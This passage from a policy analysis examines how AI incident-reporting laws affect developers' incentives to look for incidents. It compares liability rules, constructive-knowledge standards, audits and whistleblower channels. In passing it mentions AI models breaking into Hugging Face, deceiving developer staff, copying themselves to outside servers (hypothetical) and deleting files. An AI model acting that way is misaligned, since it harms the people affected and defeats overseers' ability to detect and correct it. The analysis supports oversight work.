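### The chance that somebody else finds the incident

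In the previous section's example, outsiders had a 20% chance of finding the harm if the firm did not investigate. With a fine of 125, not investigating cost the firm 25 (20% of 125), while investigating cost it 80. Raising the outsiders' chance increases only the cost of not investigating. The two costs are equal when the chance is 80 ÷ 125, or 64%, and above that the firm investigates. At 80%, the firm is no more likely to be caught if it investigates than if it doesn't, and it gains 20 by investigating, the same amount as society does.

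If the firm must report whatever it finds, the cost of looking rises to 92.5 and the threshold to 74%. However, if outsiders expose the incident first, the firm may lose more than the fine, because customers and investors may conclude that it is careless or dishonest. The table shows what happens if exposure costs a further 50.

| Version of the example | Cost of looking | Firm looks if outsiders' chance exceeds |
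|---|---|---|
| Liability only | 80 | 64% |
| Duty to report | 92.5 | 74% |
| Duty to report; exposure costs a further 50 | 92.5 | 53% |
| Duty to report; nobody can undo the harm | 135 | Never looks |
| Duty to report; nobody can undo the harm; exposure costs a further 50 | 135 | 77% |

The last two rows matter most for AI, because many reportable incidents involve a death or an injury. In those cases, the fine alone never makes looking worthwhile, so the firm looks only if exposure would harm it apart from the fine, or if it wants to prevent the next incident.

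Outsiders have exposed incidents that companies had not announced. Customers and card companies revealed the theft of card data from the retailer Target before Target confirmed it. Hackers who had stolen 6.5 million encrypted passwords from LinkedIn posted them online to get help cracking them. The victim of an AI incident may also be well equipped to notice it, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Employees can talk too, and they may know about incidents that have no outside victim.

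*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combined three public databases, removed duplicates and counted 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and 6 September 2026. About two thirds came from a database that groups news reports. The count gives some idea of how much outsiders record, but it covers far more than the incidents that the state laws define and includes only what somebody noticed. It therefore cannot show whether outsiders' chance of noticing such an incident is nearer 20% or 64%.

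### If the developer pays for all the harm

Polinsky and Shavell found one case in which a duty to disclose does not discourage testing. Under strict liability, customers know that the firm will compensate them for any harm, so they will pay as much for a dangerous product as for a safe one. The firm therefore gains no sales by hiding bad results, and it has the same reason to test whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary.

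That reason may still be too weak. Under strict liability, harm is one of the firm's own costs, so testing helps it set a better price, and having to disclose is no longer a disadvantage. But in the previous section's two numerical examples, testing is worth exactly as much as it was under mandatory disclosure without liability, so when the harm is usually high, no firm tests under either rule.

If customers can protect themselves, a strictly liable firm may even want to publish bad news about its product. A developer that had to pay for every file its coding agent deleted would want customers to keep backups, so it would have a reason to tell them that the agent can delete files. Polinsky and Shavell add that this works only if the law refuses compensation to customers who fail to take reasonable precautions.

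Current liability for AI harms probably does not meet the condition. In the United States, victims often have to prove negligence, and product-liability claims about a design or a missing warning usually depend on what was reasonable. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a negligence rule has the same effect as no liability because firms take the care that the law requires, pay nothing, and leave customers to bear the remaining harm. A duty to disclose can then discourage testing. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, comes closer to strict liability. Victims do not have to prove fault, but they must generally show that the product was defective and caused their injury.

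In the model, strict liability also means that every victim gets paid. In practice, victims get paid only if they discover that an AI model harmed them and the developer has enough money. A disaster large enough to count as a catastrophic risk under the state laws could bankrupt a smaller developer. Where victims may never find out, Pfaff and Sanchirico's objection applies again, because strict liability produces too little investigation if looking makes a firm easier to catch.

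### Lower penalties for firms that report

Regulators can encourage reporting by lowering the penalty for offenders who report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled an authority that inspects a fraction *p* of the population and imposes a penalty *s* on anyone it catches. An offender who stays silent expects to pay *ps* on average. If the authority accepts *ps* from anyone who confesses, offenders lose nothing by confessing, and breaking the law is no more attractive than before. The authority also no longer has to inspect those who confess.

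Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms break a rule. The authority inspects 20% of firms, at $10,000 each, and fines each offender it catches $500,000. Without confessions, it inspects 200 firms for $2 million. If it lets offenders confess for $100,000, all 100 do so, and it inspects 20% of the other 900 for $1.8 million. It collects $10 million in fines either way. Early reports may also let the authorities limit the damage, as Kaplow and Shavell note for toxic spills.

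However, these offenders already know what they have done. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that real offenders may not, and give the example of a firm that does not realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. In the running example, a firm that has investigated faces an 80% chance of a fine of 125, so it will confess if the authority accepts 100. That discount lowers the cost of looking from 92.5 to 80 and brings the threshold back from 74% to 64%. This cancels the cost that the duty to report added, but a firm that expects to pay only 25 if it stays ignorant will still not look.

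Pfaff and Sanchirico also doubt that the authority would save as much as Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests. The authority must stay ready to inspect, or firms will stop believing the threat that makes them confess. It must also inspect some of the firms that have not investigated, because they have nothing to confess.

The state AI laws already impose no penalty on a developer that reports on time, but they do not reduce what it may owe for the harm itself.

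### What exposure costs in practice

Share prices offer some evidence on whether being found out costs a company more than coming forward. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Amir, Levi and Livne, describes their study of cyberattacks on listed companies, with data from 2010 to 2015. The study compared 143 attacks that companies disclosed with 47 that they withheld, meaning that the company had known about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it when an outsider discovered it.

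| Average fall in share price | Disclosed attacks | Withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Three days after the news | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| One month after the news | 0.72% | 3.56% |

Part of the gap exists because companies hid the worse attacks. With severity and company characteristics held constant, share prices still fell about 1.2 percentage points more for withheld attacks than for disclosed ones in the first few days. This extra drop looks like a penalty for being caught hiding an attack. Because the companies in the withheld group knew about their attacks, the comparison does not test whether investors would also punish a company that failed to notice one.

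The study also suggests that many companies think they can escape exposure. Amir, Levi and Livne estimate that managers disclose an attack only once investors see at least a 40% chance that one has happened. They get this figure by assuming that the largest loss companies will disclose is twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44%, and dividing that by the 3.56% average loss for withheld attacks. The 40% figure measures how suspicious investors already are, not the chance that they will eventually find out, so it is not comparable with the 64% threshold. Companies that withheld attacks had fewer analysts following them, which fits the idea that outside scrutiny encourages disclosure.

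Later research makes the size of the penalty less certain. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, studied incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.89%. Share prices of similar companies tend to move together, and news of an incident makes prices more volatile. After correcting for both, they could not distinguish the overall fall from zero, although prices fell on average by 1.3% after data breaches and 5.2% after incidents in the health sector. They detected no effect from which source, such as Reuters or Twitter, published the news first, but this does not show whether it matters who discovered the incident.

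Large companies may have little to fear from reporting an incident. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, examined 54 filings by 36 American companies under a federal rule on disclosing serious cyber incidents. Shares fell by 3.07% on average between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. Block did not adjust these figures for wider market movements, and every company in the sample had disclosed its own incident. If the pattern holds for AI, a large developer has little reason to avoid learning about incidents just because it would have to report them, though investors may not punish it much for a bad incident either.

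In *Do nonprofessional investors care about how and when data breaches are disclosed?*, Cheng and Walton (2019) found that these investors judged a company more harshly when it announced a breach itself than when an outsider did, which counts against this view. They judged it most harshly when it announced the breach itself after a long delay. Because that delay includes the time the company took to notice the breach, finding breaches sooner would shorten it. Nanyang Technological University (2026) likewise reports that rapid disclosure strengthens investors' confidence, although share prices tend to recover within days anyway.

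A company that finds an incident first also has some control over when the public hears of it. *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (2022) estimated that companies lost a median of $347 million in market value when they announced a breach on a day with an average amount of other news, but only $85 million on a much busier news day. Some companies may also falsify the timeline. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* found that firms suspected of misreporting when they discovered an incident tended to file near the legal deadline. Firms like these have a reason to look for incidents, but they do not give the authorities an honest report on time.

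### Harm that outsiders cannot trace

The argument is weakest for harm that outsiders cannot see or cannot connect with a model. Someone who steals a model's weights to use them has good reason to keep quiet, unlike the hackers who posted LinkedIn's passwords. When a model deceives its developer's staff during internal work, there is no customer to notice and complain. If outsiders have a 5% chance of learning about such an incident, not looking costs the firm in the example about 6, while looking costs 80.

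Even when a harm is obvious, its connection to a model may not be. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the police may find the criminal without learning which model helped, or that any model did. The evidence may exist only in the developer's logs, and a developer that deletes them after a week also makes it harder for anyone else to establish the connection later. Keeping fewer records therefore reduces the developer's risk of being found out, and that risk was supposed to be one of its main reasons for looking.

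Share-price studies include only incidents that somebody eventually revealed, so they cannot measure this problem. Amir, Levi and Livne note that public companies disclosed about 300 cyberattacks in the period they studied, while one industry report put the number of data breaches in the American private sector above 20,000. The larger figure includes private companies and minor breaches, so the difference is not the number of attacks that companies concealed. But the researchers expect that most unreported attacks will never come to light.

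## The view that firms should be held to what they should have known

The argument that reporting deadlines reward ignorance holds only if the deadline depends on when a firm actually learns of an incident. If the deadline can also start when the firm should have known (constructive knowledge), a firm that doesn't look gains no extra time, and may be late before it knows it has anything to report. American law on health data has worked this way since 2009.

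In the running example with a duty to report, looking costs the firm 92.5 and not looking costs it 25, because outsiders find the harm only 20% of the time. Suppose a firm that did not look must also pay a penalty for late reporting when outsiders find the harm. A penalty of 62.5 would add 12.5 to the cost of not looking, the same amount that the duty to report added to the cost of looking. But to make the firm look, the penalty would have to exceed 337.5, more than three times the harm, because the firm's liability for the harm also discourages looking.

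Under a constructive-knowledge standard, a fairly modest penalty can therefore stop a reporting law from making ignorance more attractive, but overcoming the fear of liability takes a very large one. Both figures are for a court that always agrees the firm should have known, and they double if it agrees only half the time.

### Health data: what diligence would have revealed

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and similar organisations to notify affected patients within 60 days of discovering a data breach. Under its regulations, a breach counts as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it or would have known of it by exercising reasonable diligence. Reasonable diligence means the care expected from a business trying to meet a legal requirement in similar circumstances.

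Suppose an intruder copies patient records on 1 March and nobody at the hospital opens the access logs until 1 June. If a diligent hospital would have found the breach by 31 March, the 60-day reporting period ended on 30 May, two days before anyone opened the logs.

The regulations also treat an organisation as knowing whatever any member of its workforce or any agent, other than the person who committed the breach, knows or would have known with reasonable diligence. Without that exception, a hospital's 60 days would start as soon as an employee snooped in a patient's file. If a contractor is the hospital's agent, which depends largely on how much control the hospital has over its work, the hospital is treated as discovering a breach on the day the contractor does. If the contractor is independent, the hospital's 60 days start when the contractor tells it.

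### Medical devices: what any employee knows

Once a medical device manufacturer becomes aware that its product may have caused a death or serious injury, it has 30 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration. Under the agency's rules, 21 CFR Part 803, a manufacturer becomes aware when any of its employees acquires information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. If a surgeon tells a sales representative that a pump stopped during an operation and the patient died, the 30 days begin, even if the representative tells nobody.

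The limit is five working days for the most urgent cases, where the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. That shorter period depends on what a narrower group knows, mainly people who supervise technical or regulatory staff and people whose job is to handle adverse event reports.

This rule imputes knowledge broadly, but it is not a constructive knowledge standard, because an employee must actually have the information. It does limit what a manufacturer can gain by staying ignorant after the first complaint, because the report must include what the manufacturer could learn by contacting the hospital or testing the device, as well as what is already in its files.

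### Personal data in Europe: reasonable certainty and a duty to detect

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organisation 72 hours, where feasible, to report a breach of personal data after becoming "aware" of it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers an organisation aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data (*Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, EDPB, 2023).

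After a first alert, the organisation may investigate briefly before it counts as aware. The EDPB does not say how many days this may take, but it expects the investigation to start as soon as possible and, except in unusual cases, to finish soon after the alert. In a consultation reply, *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, Tavares called "aware" a bit vague and asked whether a company must supply evidence of when it became aware.

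The investigation is only for establishing whether a breach happened. If an employee loses a USB stick full of unencrypted personal data, the company is aware when it realises that the stick is missing, even if it never learns whether anyone read the files. The 72 hours start then, and they include the time the company needs to assess the danger to the people affected. In *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines*, the law firm Wyrick Robbins similarly warns, based on a companion set of EDPB guidelines, that companies probably cannot delay the clock by assessing the risk first.

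The standard described so far is actual knowledge, with a little time to check. But the GDPR also requires organisations to have the technical and organisational means to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. The EDPB interprets this as a duty to ensure they become aware of breaches in good time. It suggests tools such as log analysers, and expects staff to report what they find to the right level of management. If an organisation doesn't act promptly on an alert and the breach turns out to be real, it may have broken the duty to notify. Lacking adequate security measures is a separate infringement, which the regulator can sanction separately.

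If an organisation carelessly fails to notice a breach, HIPAA counts the reporting deadline from an earlier date, so the organisation reports late. The GDPR does not change the deadline, but makes it a separate offence to have no means of detecting breaches. The European approach is easier to enforce in one respect, because a regulator can show that a company had no monitoring without proving when better monitoring would have caught a particular breach.

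Europe is more lenient about contractors. A company that processes data for another must tell its client about a breach "without undue delay", and need not assess the risk first. According to the EDPB, the client in principle becomes aware only when the contractor tells it. A contractor that reports late therefore delays the client's deadline, although the contractor may itself be breaking the law.

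The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours and to require reports only for higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The proposal was not yet law in late May 2026, when EU governments were still negotiating a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

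The longer deadline would not change what awareness means, but the higher threshold may matter more. At present, organisations must report a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, so they report when in doubt. If they had to report only high-risk breaches, an organisation that had not studied a breach's severity could more easily argue that it had nothing to report.

### Triggers that depend on the firm's own conclusion

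American securities law relies much more on the firm's own judgment. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, roughly meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company could therefore try to delay disclosure by delaying that determination.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) anticipated this in its final rule, which required companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering an incident whether it was serious enough to report. A company would break the rule if a board committee postponed its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, or if the company lengthened its internal deadlines for assessing severity to support a late decision. If intruders have reached its most valuable systems, a company may know enough to decide before it knows the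 full extent of the damage.

These safeguards mostly compare a company with its own past behaviour. The SEC rejected a request for a safe harbour, reasoning that following normal internal practices and disclosure controls would be enough to show good faith. A company that normally works slowly can therefore continue to do so. The rule also generally doesn't require a company to seek information from its suppliers outside their regular channels of communication, so it creates little pressure to look for incidents on other firms' systems.

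On 10 April 2026, five trade associations asked the SEC to rescind the rule or narrow it considerably, according to the law blog Free Writings. One of them, the securities industry's association, published the request as *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (SIFMA, 2026). The rule remained in place in June, when Pape (2026) reported in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* that bank groups were still trying to have it dropped.

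The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, uses a trigger closer to those in the AI laws. It will give companies in sectors such as energy and health care 72 hours from when they "reasonably believe" that a substantial cyber incident has occurred. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which will receive the reports, said in its 2024 proposal that a company may need some preliminary analysis to form this belief. It expected technical experts, rather than executives, to finish that analysis within hours. A company could not delay the deadline until its board met, but the 72 hours would start only after the company had noticed a possible incident.

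No private company has yet had to meet this deadline. CISA missed its October 2025 date for a final rule, and a new target of May 2026, reported by the law firm Alston & Bird, also passed. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Its text was not public in early October, when the law firm Wiley listed the reporting triggers among the points that had drawn significant comment, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The final definition may therefore differ from the one proposed in 2024.

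### Where the AI laws fall

In the first section's hypothetical death, the alert came on day 20, the analyst formed a reasonable belief on day 25, confirmation came on day 40 and the lawyers made their finding on day 55. Without a monitor, the developer would have heard from a journalist on day 200. The table shows when the clock would probably start under each standard.

| Standard | Developer with a monitor | Developer without one |
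|---|---|---|
| HIPAA: known, or knowable with reasonable diligence | Day 25 at the latest | When a diligent developer would have found out, perhaps day 25 |
| GDPR: reasonable certainty after a short investigation | About day 25 | About day 200, with a possible sanction for having no means of detection |
| Medical devices: any employee has information suggesting an event | Day 25 | Day 200 |
| New York, Illinois, FRONTIER Act: learning facts that establish a reasonable belief | Day 25, possibly day 20 | Day 200 |
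| CIRCIA, AI Incident Reporting Act: firm reasonably believes | Day 25 | Day 200 |
| California: discovering the incident | Day 25 or 40 | Day 200, or once the developer confirms the evidence |
| Securities rule: firm's own determination | Day 55, if the delay was reasonable | After day 200, once the firm decides |

Most of the standards give similar dates for the developer with a monitor. The dates differ much more for the developer without one, and only HIPAA's wording starts that developer's reporting period before the journalist calls.

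Three hypothetical cases show how far "reasonable belief" reaches. In each, a developer's model has copied itself to an outside server, in circumstances that make this a reportable incident. At the first developer, an engineer reads the log and dismisses the episode as a software bug. The 72 hours have still started in New York and Illinois if a reasonable person with the same facts would have recognised an incident. At the second, the same log exists but nobody has read it. The developer can argue that it has not "learned" the facts, although a court might disagree if the log was easy to check. The third never recorded what its model did, so it has no facts from which anyone could form a belief. Under HIPAA's wording, all three could be late if a diligent developer would have kept the log and read it.

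Even where a law requires actual knowledge, American courts can sometimes treat a company as knowing a fact it never confirmed. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court did so where the company believed that the fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who refuses to open a specific alert after hearing what it probably contains might meet that test. A company that never bought a monitor almost certainly would not, because it has no particular incident in mind.

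Article 73 of the EU's AI Act does not define awareness either, but the European Commission's guidance could. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template, announced in *AI Act* (European Commission, 2025). The draft covers what counts as a serious incident, what each party must do, and how Article 73 fits with other EU reporting duties. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gave 7 November 2025 as the deadline for comments and 2 August 2026 as the date the final version was expected to apply, which was then also the start date for Article 73. Companies cannot treat the draft's position on awareness as settled, and even final guidance from the Commission does not bind the courts.

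If an AI incident also exposes personal data, a company may have to determine when it became aware of the incident under both Article 73 and the GDPR. Regulators would then have a good reason to use the EDPB's test for Article 73 too, since a company could hardly be reasonably certain of the incident under one law and unaware of it under the other. The two dates could still differ, because a company may know that data leaked before it knows that an AI system caused the leak.

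### Hindsight

If firms are held to what they should have known, somebody has to decide after the event what a careful firm would have noticed. By then everyone knows which alert mattered. In an earlier example, a monitor raised 50 serious alerts a year, and one was a real incident. If the 50 looked alike, each had a 2% chance of being real when it arrived, and a firm that set one aside after a quick check may have acted sensibly. A court that sees only the alert that preceded a death may find it hard to believe that the quick check was reasonable.

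Regulators can reduce the problem by judging the firm's process instead of its result. They can examine how it sorted all 50 alerts, how quickly it checked them, and whether it treated the fatal one differently from the rest. The short investigation period the EDPB allows also helps, because a firm that starts checking promptly is not late merely because its suspicion proves correct.

A harder problem is that a constructive-knowledge standard, while giving firms more reason to look for incidents early, gives them less reason to report those they find late. Suppose a developer with poor monitoring discovers the death on day 200, and a diligent developer would have known by day 25. Under a 72-hour deadline with constructive knowledge, the report was due on day 28. Reporting now means admitting that it is 172 days late, so the developer may prefer to say nothing and hope that nobody else finds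 out. Under New York's wording, it could still report on time. Legislators could offset this disincentive by reducing the penalty for firms that report old incidents voluntarily, though too large a reduction would again leave firms with little reason to monitor well.

### Too many reports

A firm that fears a penalty for reporting late but faces none for reporting needlessly will report anything doubtful. Suppose filing a report costs a developer $5,000 in staff and legal time, and it expects a $1 million fine if it doesn't report an alert that turns out to be real. It will then file whenever the chance of a real incident is above 0.5%. If it gets 50 alerts a year, each with a 2% chance of being real, it will file 50 reports, and on average 49 of them will be false alarms.

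The law does not require this, since a 2% chance is not a reasonable belief. But a constructive standard makes it harder for a firm to predict how a court will judge the alert, and filing an unnecessary report takes little effort and protects the firm if the court disagrees with it. If officials then receive mostly false alarms, they may read the important report late or not at all, which defeats the purpose of a short deadline.

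Companies have raised this objection to both American cybersecurity rules. Commenters on CIRCIA told CISA that its definition of a reportable incident would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. LexBlog reports that the bank associations say the securities rule produces premature disclosures that are less useful to investors, and link these to class actions based on incomplete information. Both groups would save money under narrower rules, so their claims deserve some skepticism. The European regulators have less motive to exaggerate. According to Bright Defense, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported the higher threshold for GDPR reports in February 2026, which suggests that they don't need all the notices they receive.

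The SEC accepted that some incidents would seem material at first but turn out not to be. It concluded that waiting longer would mislead investors more, because they would trade without knowing about the incidents. That reasoning applies to AI incidents only if someone can act on an early report. An agency that could warn other developers about a dangerous fault would benefit from hearing about it early, even if some reports turned out to be false alarms.

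AI developers are also likely to file far fewer reports. CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered more than 300,000 organisations, whereas the state AI laws cover only a few companies and a narrow set of incidents. If 10 developers each filed 50 reports a year, a state would receive about 10 a week. A small office could read these, although it would need technical staff to tell which ones mattered. The federal AI Incident Reporting Act, which includes some near misses, would probably produce more reports.

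Much of the over-reporting comes from uncertainty about what starts the reporting clock, and clearer wording would reduce it. A law could state that an unverified automated alert does not start the clock if the developer begins checking it within, say, 24 hours. A developer with a sensitive monitor would then not have to report every alert, but the rule would not protect a developer that left its alerts unread.

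### No settled standard of diligence

A hospital can find out fairly easily what reasonable diligence requires. HIPAA's security rules oblige it to record activity in systems that hold patient data and to review those records regularly, and regulators, insurers and auditors have had years to compare hospitals' practices. AI developers have no similar body of practice. Nobody has settled how many of a coding agent's actions a developer should log, how long it should keep the logs, or how often a person should check the AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

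A court could start with what developers have promised. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a developer states that it reviews its agents' activity every day, a court could reasonably treat it as knowing what a daily review would have shown. But this gives developers a reason to promise less, much as the securities rule lets a company keep slow procedures.

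Comparing developers with one another avoids that problem, but fails if all of them monitor too little. But courts are not bound by an industry's habits. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, which would have warned them of the weather, even though few tugs carried radios. The case was fairly easy because radios were cheap, reliable and clearly useful. A judge deciding whether a developer should have caught a model's deception would have to assess monitoring methods that are new, imperfect and partly secret. The developer's own staff would be among the few people who understand them.

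## The view that the law should require or reward detection

If firms are liable for what they should have known, a court has to decide after an incident how hard they should have looked for problems. Legislators could settle that in advance by reducing fines for firms that have investigated, or by requiring firms to investigate and having auditors check. On this view, the wording of the trigger for the reporting deadline matters less than what a firm gains or loses by investigating. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has rewarded firms that investigate, and several AI laws and bills require developers to do so.

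### Two fines instead of one

In the running example, looking costs the firm 80 and not looking costs it 25. The fine is 125 either way, but the regulator catches only 20% of firms that have not looked, compared with 80% of those that have. Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark solution is to set a separate fine for each group, so that the expected fine equals the harm of 100 in both cases. A firm that investigated but did not fix the fault still pays 125 if caught. A firm that never investigated pays 500 if caught, because 20% of 500 is 100. Not looking now costs the firm 100 and looking still costs 80, so the firm looks. Both the firm and society gain 20 as a result.

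In the same example, fining every firm 500 failed because firms that had investigated would then spend 150 to prevent a harm of 100. Under the benchmark, only firms that did not investigate face the higher fine. A firm that investigated pays the lower one even if it fixed nothing and told nobody.

The solution is hard to apply to AI incidents. If outsiders had only a 5% chance of finding a hidden harm, the fine for not looking would have to be 2,000, or 20 times the harm. Regulators could not set fines this way under the state AI laws, which cap penalties at $1 million or $3 million however large the harm is. Many AI incidents are also irreversible, and in those cases looking still costs the firm 110, compared with 100 for not looking. The two fines stop the law from punishing the firm for looking, but the firm must still pay for the investigation, which is a reason to order or pay firms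 to look.

### Signs that a firm has looked

A regulator usually cannot see whether a firm investigated, and the firm has a reason to lie about it. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore suggest three things the regulator can observe instead.

One is how the regulator found the violation. A regulator that comes across a revealing document has some evidence that the firm looked, and should lower the fine. In their example, the regulator catches 30% of firms that investigated and 15% of firms that did not. It finds revealing documents in 70% of its cases against firms that investigated, but in only 20% of its cases against firms that did not. If the harm is 100, a fine of 133 with documents and 800 without them makes every firm expect to pay 100. (Their text gives the lower fine as one third of the harm, but the sums work only if it is one and a third times the harm.)

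To set these fines, the regulator must know how investigating changes the chance of each kind of discovery. The calculated fines can also be absurd. With the running example's 80% and 20% chances of detection and the same shares of documents, the regulator would have to pay the firm 100 whenever it found a revealing document.

Disclosure is a simpler sign that a firm has looked. The regulator could charge a firm 100 for a fault it reports and 500 for one the regulator catches. A firm that has looked and found a fault then expects to pay 400 if it stays silent, so it reports, while a firm that has not looked has nothing to report. This works only if the reports are honest. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms may confess to small violations to draw attention away from serious ones, and that a firm that has not investigated may even invent a moderate violation for the same purpose.

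Their last suggestion, which they call inverse negligence, is an extra fine for any fault that the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. A firm that knew of a fault causing a harm of 100 would spend 40 to repair it, so leaving it unrepaired suggests that the firm never looked for it. To impose this fine, however, the regulator must know what the repair would have cost. It could estimate this for a leaking valve, but probably not for a model that deceives its developer, since there may be no reliable repair.

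The table shows the fines each method needs in the running example. In every row, looking costs the firm 80 and not looking costs it 100.

| What the regulator observes | Lower fine | Higher fine |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the firm investigated | 125 if it did | 500 if it did not |
| How the regulator found the harm | −100 with revealing documents | 650 without them |
| Whether the firm disclosed the fault | 100 if it did | 500 if it did not |
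| Whether the firm would have fixed the fault | 125 if it would not | 875 if it would |

None of the AI laws and bills described here sets fines by a formula like these. The AI Incident Reporting Act, one of the two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest. It would have the Secretary of Commerce consider a developer's culpability and its good-faith efforts to comply when setting a penalty. A developer with careful monitoring could argue for a lower fine but could not know in advance how much lower.

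### Duties to search

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most capable general-purpose models, requires developers who sign it to look for signs of serious incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels. According to the chapter's preamble, developers should start early because the relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time they become aware of an incident.

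These duties force a developer to learn what outsiders already know. If newspapers had linked a death to its model, a signatory could hardly claim not to have noticed. But the duties do much less to uncover incidents that no outsider has seen, such as a model deceiving the developer's own engineers. For its own monitoring, a signatory need only "consider" the methods the chapter gives as examples.

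Signatories must keep the information they gather about incidents for at least five years, but this does not help if they never gathered it. The EU's AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems, which must record events automatically. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Code's commitment on incident reporting sets no comparable minimum on logging for general-purpose models. It requires reports to include an incident's root cause and dates, but not the date the developer became aware of the incident.

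### Periodic reports

California's SB 53 has a separate rule for models that a company uses internally. A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the state in writing. A developer cannot postpone a report by not looking for risks, but it may have less to put in it. On a narrow reading of "any assessment", a developer that made none would have nothing to send. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing risk from internal use, although they write the framework themselves.

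The FRONTIER Act, the broader bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would tighten this arrangement. It would require a summary of "an assessment", which is harder to supply without having done one. The schedule would be quarterly unless the government agreed to a different one. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports because developers are likely to be the first to use their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. If the gap between internal and public models grows, governments will know less about what the companies can do. Officials learn about an internal model from an incident report only after something has gone wrong, but they can learn about it earlier from a periodic report.

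Arnold and Llerena also suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for having uncovered a problem. This would protect the developers that look hardest for problems, which would otherwise appear to have the most incidents. But officials could not then tell which developer to investigate.

A short report of what a developer found does not show how hard the developer looked. Arnold and Llerena want to know, among other things, how OpenAI detected the Hugging Face break-in and how long that took. If developers answered these questions for every incident in periodic reports, and gave the share of model activity they had monitored, officials could tell whether a developer reported few incidents in a quarter because few occurred or because it was not looking for them. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the brief reports required now will supply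 such answers, so they would give agencies the power to write detailed reporting rules and to investigate.

### Reports from the public and employees

Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act give the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the government. This gives developers more reason to look for incidents, because it raises the chance that somebody else will expose one first. In the running example, that chance has to exceed 64% for the firm to have enough reason to look, or 74% if it must report what it finds. Public reports are unlikely to raise it that far for incidents inside a company. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public. A public report also does not start the developer's deadline until somebody tells the developer.

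Employees know more than the public, and SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

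This protection has a mixed effect on the developer's incentive to look, because employees can reveal an incident only if someone at the company has noticed it. If whistleblowers raise the regulator's chance of catching a firm that has investigated from 80% to 95%, and the fine is 125, looking costs the firm about 89 instead of 80, while not looking still costs 25.

But employees may also know that their company is not looking for incidents. If managers switch off a monitor that the company's published framework promised, an engineer can report the broken promise before any incident occurs. Protecting these reports gives companies more reason to look, because they cannot avoid exposure by staying ignorant.

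The EU's Code is weaker on this point. It lists telling staff each year about whistleblower protection, and not retaliating against them, as examples of a healthy risk culture rather than as separate duties. The experts who led the drafting wrote that existing legal protections were limited and urged the EU's AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers. The office opened one in November 2025.

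### Audits

An auditor can check whether a developer looks for incidents, which the regulator in Pfaff and Sanchirico's model cannot observe. Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

The FRONTIER Act has two levels of outside review. One is an annual audit of whether large developers had followed their own frameworks. The auditor would have access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, could have no financial interest in the developer, and could not receive a fee that depended on the result. A developer that had promised very little monitoring could still pass, unless the government's minimum requirements for frameworks demanded more.

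The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would judge whether the developer's risk monitoring was adequate, including for models used internally, and would report at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay it.

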